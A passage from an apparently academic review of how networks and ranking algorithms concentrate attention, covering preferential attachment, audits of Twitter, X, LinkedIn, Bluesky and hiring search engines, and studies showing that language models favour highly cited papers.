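Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues prove both results for large homophilic networks of this kind in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022). They argue that closure can counteract homophily, contrary to a common belief that the two reinforce each other. Their proof assumes that all pairs with a shared contact are equally likely to link. If users in the example accepted suggestions from their own group three times as often, only 17 per cent of the new links would be mixed, and the network would become more segregated. An auditor therefore needs data on which suggestions people accept as well as which ones they see.

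*Engineering Social Networks* (2026) estimates direct links and closure separately among students assigned to groups. The effects of social groups interacted strongly with closure, and simulations that omitted closure understated the effect of changing group composition. The estimates for classrooms were too imprecise to separate the two processes reliably.

The opposite mistake is also possible, as the title of *Nodal heterogeneity can induce ghost triadic effects in relational event models* (2022) indicates. Two very sociable people will probably know many of the same people and also know each other, even if nobody introduced them. A model that ignores lasting differences in sociability may count their link as closure.

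### Past success or lasting differences

Lasting differences between creators can also look like the rich-get-richer effect. Suppose half of a platform's creators gain one follower a month and the other half gain three, regardless of how many they already have. After a year, the creators with more followers will be gaining new ones faster, even though their existing followers didn't help them attract more.

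Dated links help to separate the two explanations. The basic technique, Jeong's method, divides the number of new links that go to people with a given degree by the number of such people. For example, if 1,000 people with 10 links gain 50 new ones in a month, the rate is 0.05 per person. If 100 people with 20 links gain 10 in the same month, their rate is 0.1. The rate doubles when the degree doubles, as preferential attachment predicts. If those 100 people had gained only 7 links, their rate would have been 0.07, or 1.4 times that of the first group, which is a weaker form of the effect.

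Researchers often describe the rate as proportional to degree raised to a power a. In strict preferential attachment, a is 1, and in the weaker case above it is about 0.5. If a is greater than 1, one person eventually receives all the new links.

*PAFit* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2017) adds a fitness value for each person, which represents their attractiveness at any given degree. A person's chance of gaining a link is proportional to their fitness multiplied by the effect of their degree. The method can estimate both because the data show the same person at different degrees. Someone with high fitness gains links quickly even when they have few, whereas a rich-get-richer effect makes people gain links faster as they accumulate more. The method finds the values that best explain the whole history, with penalties that stop the estimates from following every random fluctuation.

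Ignoring fitness exaggerates the rich-get-richer effect. In a simulated network with a true exponent of 0.5, Pham and colleagues estimated 0.60 when they assumed equal fitness, and 0.52 when they estimated fitness as well. They then estimated both effects for 1,498 scientists who study networks, using collaborations up to 2007. The chance of gaining a new collaborator rose almost in proportion to the number a scientist already had, and scientists also differed in fitness. The data came from the bibliographies of two review articles, which probably left out many less prominent researchers.

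Fitness covers everything that makes someone persistently attract links at a given degree, including other people's prejudice or a constant boost from an algorithm, so it is not the same as merit. If women had lower fitness than men, the method couldn't identify the reason. The exponent doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect either, because it combines users' own choices with the recommendations they follow. Researchers would need to estimate it before and after a change in the algorithm, or separately for recommended and spontaneous links. *Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot* (2021) presents a method that does not require dates, but any such method must make assumptions about how the network grew.

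### Matched pairs and near misses

Another way to account for merit is to compare people or works that are nearly alike. Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2021), in *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations*, began with about 541,000 physics papers. Papers with a woman as first author were under-represented among the most cited, and more so towards the top. Ranking by PageRank instead of citation counts lowered women's share further.

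Kong and colleagues then paired men's papers with women's papers when the two shared more references than chance would explain, given how often other papers cited those references. Men's papers had significantly more citations in five of ten subfields. Among pairs published within three years of each other, no subfield showed a significant difference. Earlier papers tended to have more citations, and women who published first benefited about as much as men who did. The researchers conclude that the disparity comes from men's earlier arrival and cumulative advantage rather than intentional discrimination.

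That conclusion is too strong. Men's papers were still ahead in nine of the ten subfields. If the subfields were independent and gender made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The gap was also significantly larger in pairs published before 1995 than in later ones. Nobody's intentions can be inferred from citation counts. Matching papers by date also removes part of what matters in a study of ranking, since a popularity ranking can turn an early start into a lasting advantage.

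A cut-off in an official ranking allows a closer comparison, between applicants just above it and those just below. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study the grant competition mentioned earlier, a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently completed a PhD. Applicants' earlier publications and citations showed no jump at the funding line, which supports the comparison.

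Of the applicants just above the funding line, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of those just below it. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding. Of the narrow winners, 59 per cent applied again, compared with 40 per cent of the narrow losers. Winning did not measurably improve their publications or citations, so the advantage may have come from status, confidence or time to write a better proposal.

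Applying more often accounts for 5 or 8 points of the 16-point difference, depending on which group's success rate is used. The figures imply that 25 per cent of the unsuccessful applicants who applied again won, compared with 44 per cent of the earlier winners who applied again. If the unsuccessful applicants had applied at the winners' rate but kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent would have won, a rise of 5 points. At the winners' success rate, the same increase in applications adds 8 points. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because extra applications produce more wins when the success rate is higher.

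Researchers could use the same design on a search engine by comparing the last result on the first page with the first result on the second. The two results may have almost equal scores, but far more people see the first page. The comparison would measure the position effect only at the page break, just as the Dutch study applies only to applicants near the funding line.

### What a skewed distribution cannot reveal

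When researchers lack dates, matched pairs or a cut-off, they sometimes infer the process from the shape of the final distribution. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) did this with monthly earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators for extra content. Patreon does little to help fans discover creators, so most creators find their audience elsewhere. The researchers selected creators with at most one other platform and treated their Patreon earnings as a sign of how that other platform distributes attention.

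They interpret the earnings with a model in which each new unit of attention goes to a random creator with probability γ, and otherwise to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. The model produces a power law with the exponent

β = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

A lower exponent means that earnings are more concentrated. At γ = 0, when attention depends entirely on past attention, β is 2. Solving the formula for γ gives the following:

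| Creators' other platform | Exponent in 2024 | Random share of attention implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | None possible |
| Instagram | 1.84 | None possible |
| Twitch | 1.93 | None possible |
| Facebook | 1.94 | None possible |
| None (Patreon only) | 2.24 | 19% |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | 26% |

Strauss and colleagues describe exponents near 2 as consistent with almost pure preferential attachment. But the model cannot produce an exponent below 2, because that would require a negative probability. Four of the platforms have estimated exponents below 2, so some other process must have contributed on them, unless the estimates are slightly off. Creators with no other platform also have very unequal earnings, more concentrated than those of creators on Twitter/X, even though no large recommender supplies their audience.

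The conversion of attention into money may contribute to unequal earnings, and Strauss and colleagues discuss it as a confounder. Earnings equal attention multiplied by the rate at which viewers become paying fans and by the amount each fan pays. If the product of the last two factors rises with the square root of a creator's attention, an exponent of 2.2 for attention becomes 1.8 for earnings, which alone could make a moderately unequal platform look like YouTube.

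Missing data add to the uncertainty. About a third of creators hide their earnings, and the largest creators are the most likely to. The researchers estimated the missing figures mainly from the number of paying and non-paying members. When they tested the method on creators whose earnings they knew, the average error was about $81 a month, more than the median earnings on any of the platforms.

Changes over time are more informative because they remove fixed differences between platforms. Between 2021 and 2024, Instagram's exponent fell from about 2.1 to 1.84 as it moved towards algorithmic recommendations. But the number of Instagram creators in the data rose from 14,589 to 20,876, so the later sample may contain different kinds of creators. The 2024 estimate also depends on the statistical method. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the algorithm's effect with their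 data. They write that this would require creators who switch platforms or an outside shock to an algorithm's design.

Bol and colleagues note that success may be extremely skewed because small differences in ability bring large differences in recognition. Exposure, ability and willingness to pay can all generate a long tail, so the cause cannot be inferred from the tail alone.

### A worked decomposition

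An invented example shows how researchers might combine these corrections. A group makes up 30 per cent of a platform's users and holds 14 of the top 100 places in the platform's ranking. If places were proportional to group size, it would hold 30.

The first correction is for cohorts. Early joiners are a fifth of all users but hold 60 of the top 100 places. The group makes up 20 per cent of early joiners and 32.5 per cent of later joiners, who hold the other 40 places. If its share of each cohort's places matched its share of that cohort's users, the group would hold 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.325, or 25 places. Next, the researchers fit a growth model with the same joining history, preferential attachment and homophily, which predicts 20 places for the group. Of the shortfall of 16, it then appears that 5 places are due to cohorts, 5 to homophily and 6 to the ranking.

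To see how much chance matters, suppose each of the 100 places goes to a member of the group independently, with the probability p implied by each baseline. The standard deviation of the number of places the group gets is then the square root of 100 × p × (1 − p), which is between 4 and 4.6 places for these baselines.

| Baseline | Expected places | Standard deviation | Range of about 95% of outcomes | Chance of 14 or fewer |
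|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 30 | 4.6 | 21 to 39 | 0.02% |
| Adjusted for cohorts | 25 | 4.3 | 17 to 34 | 0.5% |
| Growth model with homophily | 20 | 4.0 | 12 to 28 | 8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but it could account for the last six places. A longer list would help show whether it does. If the group held 140 of the top 1,000 places and the model predicted 200, the difference would be nearly five standard deviations.

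Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because places in a rich-get-richer system are not independent. Early luck can lift several people who are connected to one another. A better test would be to run the fitted growth model thousands of times and record how often the group ends up with 14 places or fewer. The prediction of 20 is also uncertain. If the homophily estimate is compatible with 17 to 23 places, the shortfall that could be due to the ranking is 3 to 9 places, before allowing for chance.

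The choice of model also matters. A model that gives each group its own level of homophily may predict a different number from one that applies the same level to both, such as Avin and colleagues' model. Any factor the model leaves out is counted in the last step. If members of the group post less often for reasons unrelated to the platform, some of the six places reflect that lower activity rather than the ranking.

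### Why the order of the steps matters

The split also depends on which process the researchers add first. Suppose they run the model with every combination of the three processes and get these results, which are again invented:

| Processes included | Places in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Cohorts | 25 |
| Homophily | 27 |
| Ranking | 30 |
| Cohorts and homophily | 20 |
| Cohorts and ranking | 23 |
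| Homophily and ranking | 24 |
| All three | 14 |

On its own, the ranking does not lose the group any places, because it ignores group membership and the groups do not yet differ in any way that it could amplify. When the ranking is added last, the group loses six places. Adding cohorts takes away five places if they come first and ten if they come last, and adding homophily takes away between three and nine.

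Averaging over all six possible orders attributes about 7.3 of the 16 missing places to cohorts, 5.8 to homophily and 2.8 to the ranking. These averages are at best a convention for sharing out responsibility, and they do not predict what would happen if one process changed. Removing only the ranking would restore six places, removing only homophily nine, and removing only the cohort difference ten. The total is 25, more than the whole shortfall, because the processes reinforce one another. A platform deciding whether to switch off its ranking needs the figure of six.

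### When earlier recommendations shaped the network

The example assumes that the users' network formed without help from the algorithm. But if the platform has recommended people for years, the homophily researchers measure today partly reflects which suggestions users saw. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examines how much recommendations change a network's structure and the visibility of minorities over time.

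Suppose that without any earlier recommendations, the growth model would have predicted 23 places instead of 20. The algorithm's full effect would then be a loss of nine places, but the decomposition attributes three of them to homophily. The decomposition can also overstate the algorithm's effect. If earlier recommendations had connected the groups and raised the prediction from 18 to 20, the full loss would be only four places. The cohort correction has the same weakness if members of the group left the platform because the algorithm rarely showed their posts.

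Deleting every link that began as a recommendation does not restore the original network. Some of the deleted links would have formed anyway, and some of the remaining links may depend on recommendations indirectly, as when someone follows a friend they met through a recommended contact. Data from before the recommender began, like the Instagram interactions from 2014 and 2015, avoid this problem for that recommender, but they describe an older and smaller platform. On a platform that has always had recommendations, researchers would need an experiment that withholds them from whole communities long enough for new links to form.

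## Outside audits of feeds, search and hiring tools

Researchers without access to a platform's internal data can still collect follower counts, search results and feed posts. Their audits show who ends up near the top of a deployed system, but it is harder to tell from outside how much of that outcome comes from the algorithm and how much from its users.

### Men and women on Twitter

Nilizadeh, Groggel and colleagues (2016), in *Twitter's Glass Ceiling*, tested whether the gap between men and women on Twitter widened towards the top. They took a random sample of 94,645 accounts active in February 2015 and used first names and profile pictures to infer which gender other users would perceive. This gave about 26,000 men and 25,000 women. They divided the accounts into quarters by follower count and compared men with women within each quarter, then did the same for retweets. They adjusted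 for factors including the account's age, how much it posted, how many accounts it followed, whether Twitter had verified it, and its main topics.

| Quarter of accounts | Men's followers relative to women's | Men's retweets relative to women's |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.93 | No retweets |
| Second | 0.99 | No retweets |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Top | 2.24 | 1.16 |

The median woman had more followers than the median man, 200 against 163. Women were slightly ahead in the lower three quarters, but men were far ahead in the top quarter. This matches Cotter's second criterion for a glass ceiling, and the adjustments partly meet the first. However, women appeared on more user-made lists than comparable men, so the pattern did not hold for every kind of visibility.

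The sudden jump in the top quarter is partly a result of the method. Sorting accounts into quarters by followers and then comparing men's and women's followers within each quarter leaves little room for a gap in the lower quarters. Half of all the accounts had 204 followers or fewer, so if the second quarter started at 80, men in it could have at most about two and a half times as many followers as women. The top quarter included an account with 42.4 million followers, nearly a third of the sample's total, so a few celebrities could strongly affect the result. Nilizadeh and colleagues got similar results, however, from a second statistical model better suited to such uneven counts.

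Counting people instead of followers avoids the problem. *White, Man, and Highly Followed* (2017) reports that men were 57 per cent of the most-followed 1 per cent in a Twitter dataset where women were the majority. Women's share rose as the cut-off widened, and they overtook men at about the top 14 per cent. That is a glass ceiling by the looser definition, although the shares are not adjusted for differences such as account age.

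Another solution is to define the levels by something other than visibility. *Invisible Women in Digital Diplomacy* (2023) compares ambassadors on Twitter by the prestige of their diplomatic postings. Women received fewer retweets than men, and the gap was larger in the more prestigious postings. Controls reduced the overall gap but left it substantial.

None of these results isolates the effect of an algorithm. Nilizadeh and colleagues point out that famous men may have brought their offline audiences to Twitter, and verified status is a crude way to adjust for fame. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline too late to explain a gap in data from 2015, but Who to Follow was already running and could have contributed.

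### Searching for people to hire

Recruiters and customers often choose from a ranked list of people, so people ranked low can lose work. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma, Hannák and Wilson collected search results from Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. Their supplementary material describes the candidate features they compared, including experience, education, permission to work, willingness to relocate, and how closely a candidate's job title and skills matched the search.

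The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines* describes an audit of individual and group fairness, and of direct and indirect discrimination. A ranking can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a search engine ranks candidates by years of unbroken employment, and women have more career breaks than men. A woman and a man with the same record rank equally, so the ranking is fair between individuals, but women as a group still rank lower. The discrimination is indirect because the engine never uses gender. To test for direct discrimination, an auditor could submit two résumés that differ only in the candidate's name.

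In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues studied TaskRabbit, where people hire help with jobs such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr, which sells online services such as design. They collected the profiles of all 3,707 TaskRabbit workers and a sample of 9,788 from Fiverr, and paid people to label each worker's apparent gender and race from the profile picture.

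On TaskRabbit, women had an average of 33 reviews and men 59. After adjusting for completed tasks, time on the site, recent activity, ratings and "elite" status, white women had 10 per cent fewer reviews than white men, and Asian men had 13 per cent fewer. Black workers had significantly lower ratings than white workers, but the averages were close, at 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1. On Fiverr, the model's coefficient implies that Black workers had about 38 per cent fewer reviews than comparable white workers. The Fiverr model did not adjust for completed tasks, so this gap could reflect fewer jobs as well as fewer reviews per job.

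The adjusted TaskRabbit figure probably understates women's total disadvantage. A worker who appears lower in search results may get fewer jobs, and adjusting for completed jobs removes that loss from the comparison. Without adjustment, women's mean number of reviews was 44 per cent lower than men's, but their median was only 27 per cent lower, at 11 reviews against 15. This suggests the gap was widest among the busiest workers, which is consistent with a glass ceiling, but could also be because the busiest men joined earlier or worked longer hours.

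Hannák and colleagues also searched every task category in TaskRabbit's ten largest cities. They found that gender and race were related to search position after controls, but the disadvantaged group varied by city. A news report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study finds racial & gender discrimination on gig economy websites* (2016) stated that customer feedback influenced workers' positions, but the researchers called the ranking mechanism opaque and raised feedback only as a possible input. If TaskRabbit did use feedback, a worker with few reviews would rank lower, get fewer jobs and collect still fewer reviews. An analysis that adjusted for reviews could then find no bias in a ranking that passed on the bias of earlier customers.

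A more recent audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), examined the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. It found that minority groups were under-represented in the early ranks of many searches. To calculate MinSkew, one of the audit's measures, researchers usually divide each group's share of the top places by its expected share, take the logarithm, and report the lowest value. If a group is 40 per cent of candidates but 20 per cent of the top 25, its value is the logarithm of one half, or −0.69.

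Such a measure always picks out the group that did worst, so its result must be compared with chance. If a group makes up 8 per cent of candidates, there is a 43 per cent chance that a randomly ordered list will have none of its members in the top ten. Under-representation in one search is therefore weak evidence, but the evidence is much stronger if the same group loses out across many searches. The audit also followed rankings over several days, because a candidate who stays near the top for a week has more chances to be hired than one who appears there once.

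### Test accounts on X

Feeds are personalized, so an auditor cannot look up who ranks first. One solution is to create test accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. Researchers choose whom each account follows and how it behaves, so they can compare feeds without the unknown histories of real users affecting the results.

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 test accounts on X around the 2024 American presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced selection, and 30 followed nobody. The accounts never liked, clicked on or replied to anything. Software recorded their "For You" feeds four times a day from 2 October to 19 November and collected 9.79 million posts. The analysis covered posts from accounts that the test accounts did not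 follow. These posts made up more than half of the feed even for test accounts that followed someone.

The average Gini coefficient of authors' exposure was above 0.45. It was highest in the feeds of right-leaning accounts and lowest in those of accounts that followed nobody. Ye and colleagues call this moderate to high inequality, but the figure is hard to interpret for two reasons.

The researchers gave posts near the top of the feed much more weight, so that the first fifth of a feed received about 70 per cent of the attention. Under that weighting, even a feed of 500 posts by 500 different authors would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.67. Averaging over many feeds reduces this effect, but authors who rarely appear still gain or lose a lot from the position of a single post.

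Second, the calculation includes only authors who appeared. If a platform has 10,000 authors and shows 100 of them equally often, the coefficient is zero among those 100 and 0.99 among all 10,000. A chronological feed also can't serve as a baseline, because it contains only followed accounts.

The identities of the recommended accounts are better evidence of concentration. Ye and colleagues list 67 of the accounts X recommended most, 47 of which had more than a million followers. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had 203 million. A few small accounts also appear, including one with 2,846 followers. The list doesn't show that the algorithm gave popular accounts more exposure than their posts would otherwise have received, since popular accounts may post more often or attract more replies.

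The feeds of accounts that followed nobody also favoured the political right, and more so among the most recommended authors. Left-leaning authors received 66 per cent as much exposure as right-leaning ones within the top 100, 63 per cent within the top 50 and 43 per cent within the top 20. This decline towards the top resembles a glass ceiling, but 20 authors are very few, and the comparison does not adjust for how many left- and right-leaning authors were posting or how much engagement they attracted.

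Test accounts miss much of what shapes a real feed. People click, reply and follow new accounts, and the algorithm learns from those actions. They follow friends, athletes and shops as well as politicians. Even if each test account were realistic, researchers would need to know how many real users resemble it before they could estimate an author's total audience. Platforms may also treat new accounts differently. After seven days, X disabled the feeds of accounts that followed nobody. During the election period it did so immediately, which left Ye and colleagues with only about ten such accounts after 5 November.

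In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues made test accounts more active by letting a language model decide which posts each would like and whom it would follow. In November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, 80 for each of 14 invented people. The accounts for each person shared the same instructions, but some showed the platform a different age, gender or location. The researchers assigned these differences at random, so they could separate the platform's response to a profile from its response to behaviour.

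Averaged over all 14 people, changing the profile made little difference to how political, toxic or partisan the feed was. For individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would predict, but they went in different directions. These results concern the gender of readers, and the accounts never posted anything, so the results do not show whether X gives male and female authors different reach.

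### What real users saw

Researchers can avoid artificial behaviour by collecting feeds from real people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, the Twitter audit mentioned earlier, uses data from 806 American users in February 2023, including each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 left-leaning with 188 right-leaning users and counted how many of them saw each account.

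Their centralisation index, which rises as the most widely seen account pulls ahead of the rest, was 0.24 for the chronological feed and 0.46 for the algorithmic one. Musk's posts reached 94 of the 376 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the algorithmic one. The second-placed account, the US president's, reached 74 and 68 respectively. The accounts just below Musk's were therefore no more dominant in absolute terms in the algorithmic feed, although it showed only about half as many different accounts overall.

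After adjusting for other account characteristics, follower count had no detectable effect on whether an account gained or lost reach under the algorithm. News organisations such as the *New York Times* and the Associated Press lost reach despite their large followings. Accounts gained reach if they posted more provocative material or if Musk had replied to or reposted them. An interaction with Musk was correlated with reaching about 1.5 more of the 376 people, but he may have chosen accounts that were already doing well.

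This is evidence against a simple rule that more followers bring more algorithmic reach. The regression left out accounts that fewer than three participants followed, so it does not show that small accounts did well. The sample also covers a period when Twitter's new owner was changing the platform quickly.

### Identical posts on Bluesky

Comparing how feeds rank different authors is difficult because authors write different things. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, addressed this by matching posts with identical text that different authors published within two hours of each other. They studied Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed with its own ranking algorithm, and recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes from February to April 2026. They found 64,853 matched sets across 250 feeds, mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

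In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. The difference was related to the author's history on that feed. When an author the feed had shown before competed with one it had not, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16 per cent of the time. Even in the 746 contests where the newcomer had more followers, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74 per cent of the time.

Wang and Singhal measured exposure as 1 divided by a post's rank, or zero if the post did not appear. Being new to the feed lowered exposure by 0.061 on average, which is the difference between fifth and about seventh place, or between tenth and about twenty-sixth. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers removed the most prolific author, and it stayed negative whichever feed they left out.

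This resembles the rich-get-richer effect in Music Lab, since the text is the same and earlier exposure correlates with later exposure, but nobody assigned the earlier exposure at random. Suppose the owner of a news feed admits posts only from approved newspapers. Only those newspapers will have a history on the feed, but the approval causes both that history and their later exposure. Wang and Singhal acknowledge that most of the algorithms are black boxes. They could test the feedback explanation by comparing the later exposure of newcomers whose first post just made the top 50 with that of newcomers whose first post just missed it.

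### Changing gender on LinkedIn

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began running their own tests. According to The Independent, two users named Gallop and Evans asked two men to publish the same content as they did at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, but the men's posts had much higher reach and engagement. Other women then changed the gender on their profiles to male and watched what happened:

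- Megan Cornish, a mental health communications strategist, reported 399 per cent more views after a week, according to The Independent. Telford, in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, wrote that Cornish's impressions quadrupled, which would be a rise of 300 per cent.
- Simone Bonnett, a social media consultant, changed pronouns and used the name "Simon E". Briefly's *Bro boost* quotes Bonnett as reporting 1,300 per cent more impressions.
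- Jo Dalton, an entrepreneur, reported a 244 per cent increase in reach, and a journalist from the AFP news agency also saw a rise over the previous week, according to Mathrubhumi.

But GlobeSt (2026) reported that others, including some women of colour, saw no improvement or even a drop after trying to appear as white men.

LinkedIn replied that it does not use demographic information to decide who gets attention, and that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how posts appear in search or the feed. The response came from the company's head of responsible AI (Hinchliffe 2025, *Fortune*). It covers only direct use of gender, but a ranking can disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it, as earlier sections showed.

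The tests cannot show whether the algorithm responded to gender either, because several things changed at once. Cornish used ChatGPT to rewrite the profile in more "agentic" language, an assertive style that people often associate with men, and Women's Agenda reports that the posts changed too. Bonnett changed a visible name, so readers may have reacted differently even if the algorithm did not. Dalton wore a stick-on moustache in a post about the experiment, which could have attracted attention whatever the gender setting.

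The test also had no control group. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) reports that LinkedIn had recently begun using language models to help choose content. Reach may therefore have been changing for many users. People are also most likely to try such a test after a period of low reach, and Cornish had been puzzling over falling reach for months. Reach that is unusually low one week often recovers the next on its own.

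People who saw a large increase also had more reason to talk about it. If 1,000 women changed their settings and one in 50 would have seen their reach triple that week by chance, 20 of them would have a striking result to share.

A better test would separate the three changes. Each volunteer would write her posts in advance, then be randomly assigned weeks with her gender set to male, weeks with a man's name, and weeks with reworded posts. Comparing each woman with herself would remove lasting differences between people, and the random order would separate the effects of the changes from trends on the platform. A break between conditions would reduce the chance that attention from one week carried over into the next.

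Such a trial can be small if the effect is as big as the reports suggest. Suppose a woman's weekly reach typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, and each volunteer spends one week with each gender setting. Fewer than 20 volunteers would usually be enough to detect a doubling of reach, but detecting a 10 per cent increase would take about 830. A small trial with no clear result would therefore rule out the large effects reported, but not a modest bias.

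Even a good trial would not show how much of a change in reach was due to readers' behaviour. If people respond less to posts under a woman's name, the algorithm may in response show those posts to fewer people. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes the same problem with view counts and concludes that only the platform's own logs could separate distribution from audience behaviour. Changing the gender field but not the visible name would avoid this problem, but would test only whether the algorithm uses that field directly.

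To test for a glass ceiling in the strict sense, the trial would also have to include women with small, medium and very large followings. Under such a ceiling, a man's name would help the women with the largest followings most. Auditors could not test this with newly created accounts, which have no audience, so they would need the cooperation of women who are already prominent.

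## Academic search and language models that recommend people and papers

Researchers who study scholarship have a full list of candidates and a history of who received attention when, while outside auditors of feeds and hiring tools rarely have either. Every citation is a public link with a date, and open databases such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar list the papers and authors that a search engine or language model could have recommended.

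Citation gaps were already changing before language models came into use. Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Structural Inequalities in Scientific Citation Networks*, followed citations between authors in six fields. After 2010 the gender gap narrowed steadily in economics, management and political science, while in computer science it widened slightly. A gap that keeps moving in the same direction now is not evidence that language models are responsible.

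The data are weaker on groups. Bibliographic databases rarely record gender or ethnicity, so most audits infer them from names.

### Search engines that rank by citations

Google does not publish Google Scholar's ranking formula. In 2009 Jöran Beel and Bela Gipp tried to reconstruct it from search results and found that citation counts had more weight than any other factor. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) also describes traditional academic search tools as relying mainly on citation counts, which favours established researchers. Ranking papers this way could create a feedback loop, since highly cited papers get the best positions and readers cite what they find.

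Whether Google Scholar made citations more concentrated is much less certain. Google launched it for everyone in 2004, without a holdout group, while journals were moving online and the number of papers was growing quickly. Search can also spread attention, because a student who once depended on one library's journals can now find a paper from almost anywhere, even if it appears on the third page of results. No study appears to have separated these influences.

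### Reference lists generated without search

A language model that suggests references implicitly ranks papers by naming some and leaving out others. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, gave GPT-4 the opening pages of 166 machine-learning papers with the references removed and asked it to supply them without searching the web. The papers had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not reproduce their reference lists from memory. About 64 per cent of the references it suggested existed. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references, and the gap remained after controls for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

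*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment across many fields. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had, almost 275,000 in all. About 43 per cent of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, about 90 per cent were among the 10 per cent most cited papers in their field and year, and over 60 per cent were among the top 1 per cent.

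The apparent size of that tilt depends on the baseline. GPT-4o named papers in the top 1 per cent about sixty times as often as random selection would have. Human authors also cite famous work heavily, and GPT-4o's rate was a little more than twice theirs, which puts the human rate at roughly 30 per cent. Most of the sixtyfold excess therefore reflects how concentrated citations already were.

The comparison with human authors could be unfair, because GPT-4o may invent obscure references more often than famous ones, and removing the invented ones would then leave a list of famous papers. To correct for this, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's real suggestions with the same number of top-cited references from the human list. If nine suggestions for a paper were real, they compared them with the nine most cited human references. GPT-4o's real suggestions were still more highly cited.

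GPT-4o's references matched the subject of each paper about as closely as the human ones did and included fewer self-citations, so its tilt was not a sign of irrelevant suggestions. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared the same GPT-4o lists with human references and a random baseline matched by field. The citation links in GPT-4o's lists closely resembled the human pattern and differed clearly from the random one, but the text of the titles and abstracts still helped to tell human and generated lists apart.

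*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) extends the evidence to ten models, including GPT-5 variants. The median citation count of their confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, while the median paper in the four fields had between 50 and 100. However, the median paper is a poor baseline, because human authors' references also go disproportionately to highly cited papers. In a field with 99 papers that have 10 citations each and one that has 1,010, the median paper has 10 citations. But just over half of all references go to the most cited paper, so the median reference is to a paper with 1,010 citations.

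Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented references at the highest rates, and their confirmed references were the least cited. This suggests that the tilt toward highly cited work does not come only from removing invented references. If it did, the models that invented the most should have had the most cited references left.

### Choosing among papers supplied in the prompt

Many research tools retrieve candidate papers first and use a language model only to choose among them. This allows cleaner experiments, because every candidate is a real paper and the researchers control what information the model gets about it.

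Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, removed the usual signs of prominence from 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, each with 50 to 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the venues and citation counts. For each of 120 short reviews and position pieces, a model received 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten.

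Across eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, the 12 most cited papers received between 23 and 30 per cent of all citations. These papers made up 10 per cent of the total, but random choice would have given them 15.6 per cent of citations, because some papers are always cited more than others by chance. The models largely cited the same papers, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess over chance. In pilot runs without the ten-paper limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no concentration beyond chance.

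Eight human experts between them did the same selection task for 53 of the prompts, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance would produce. This comparison is less reliable than the one between models because one expert completed 41 of the 53.

Attention can therefore become concentrated even when nothing shows which papers are already popular. The models may have learned in training what a highly cited paper reads like, or they may apply similar criteria for a useful abstract. Alemohammad and colleagues cannot tell which. In the first case, the hidden citation record still influences the results through the text. In the second, the result resembles Music Lab's independent condition, where some songs did better than others even though listeners had no information about earlier downloads.

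*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) gives a language model the same papers each time, changes only the signals of authority attached to them, and records which paper the model recommends. Any change in the recommendation must then come from those signals.

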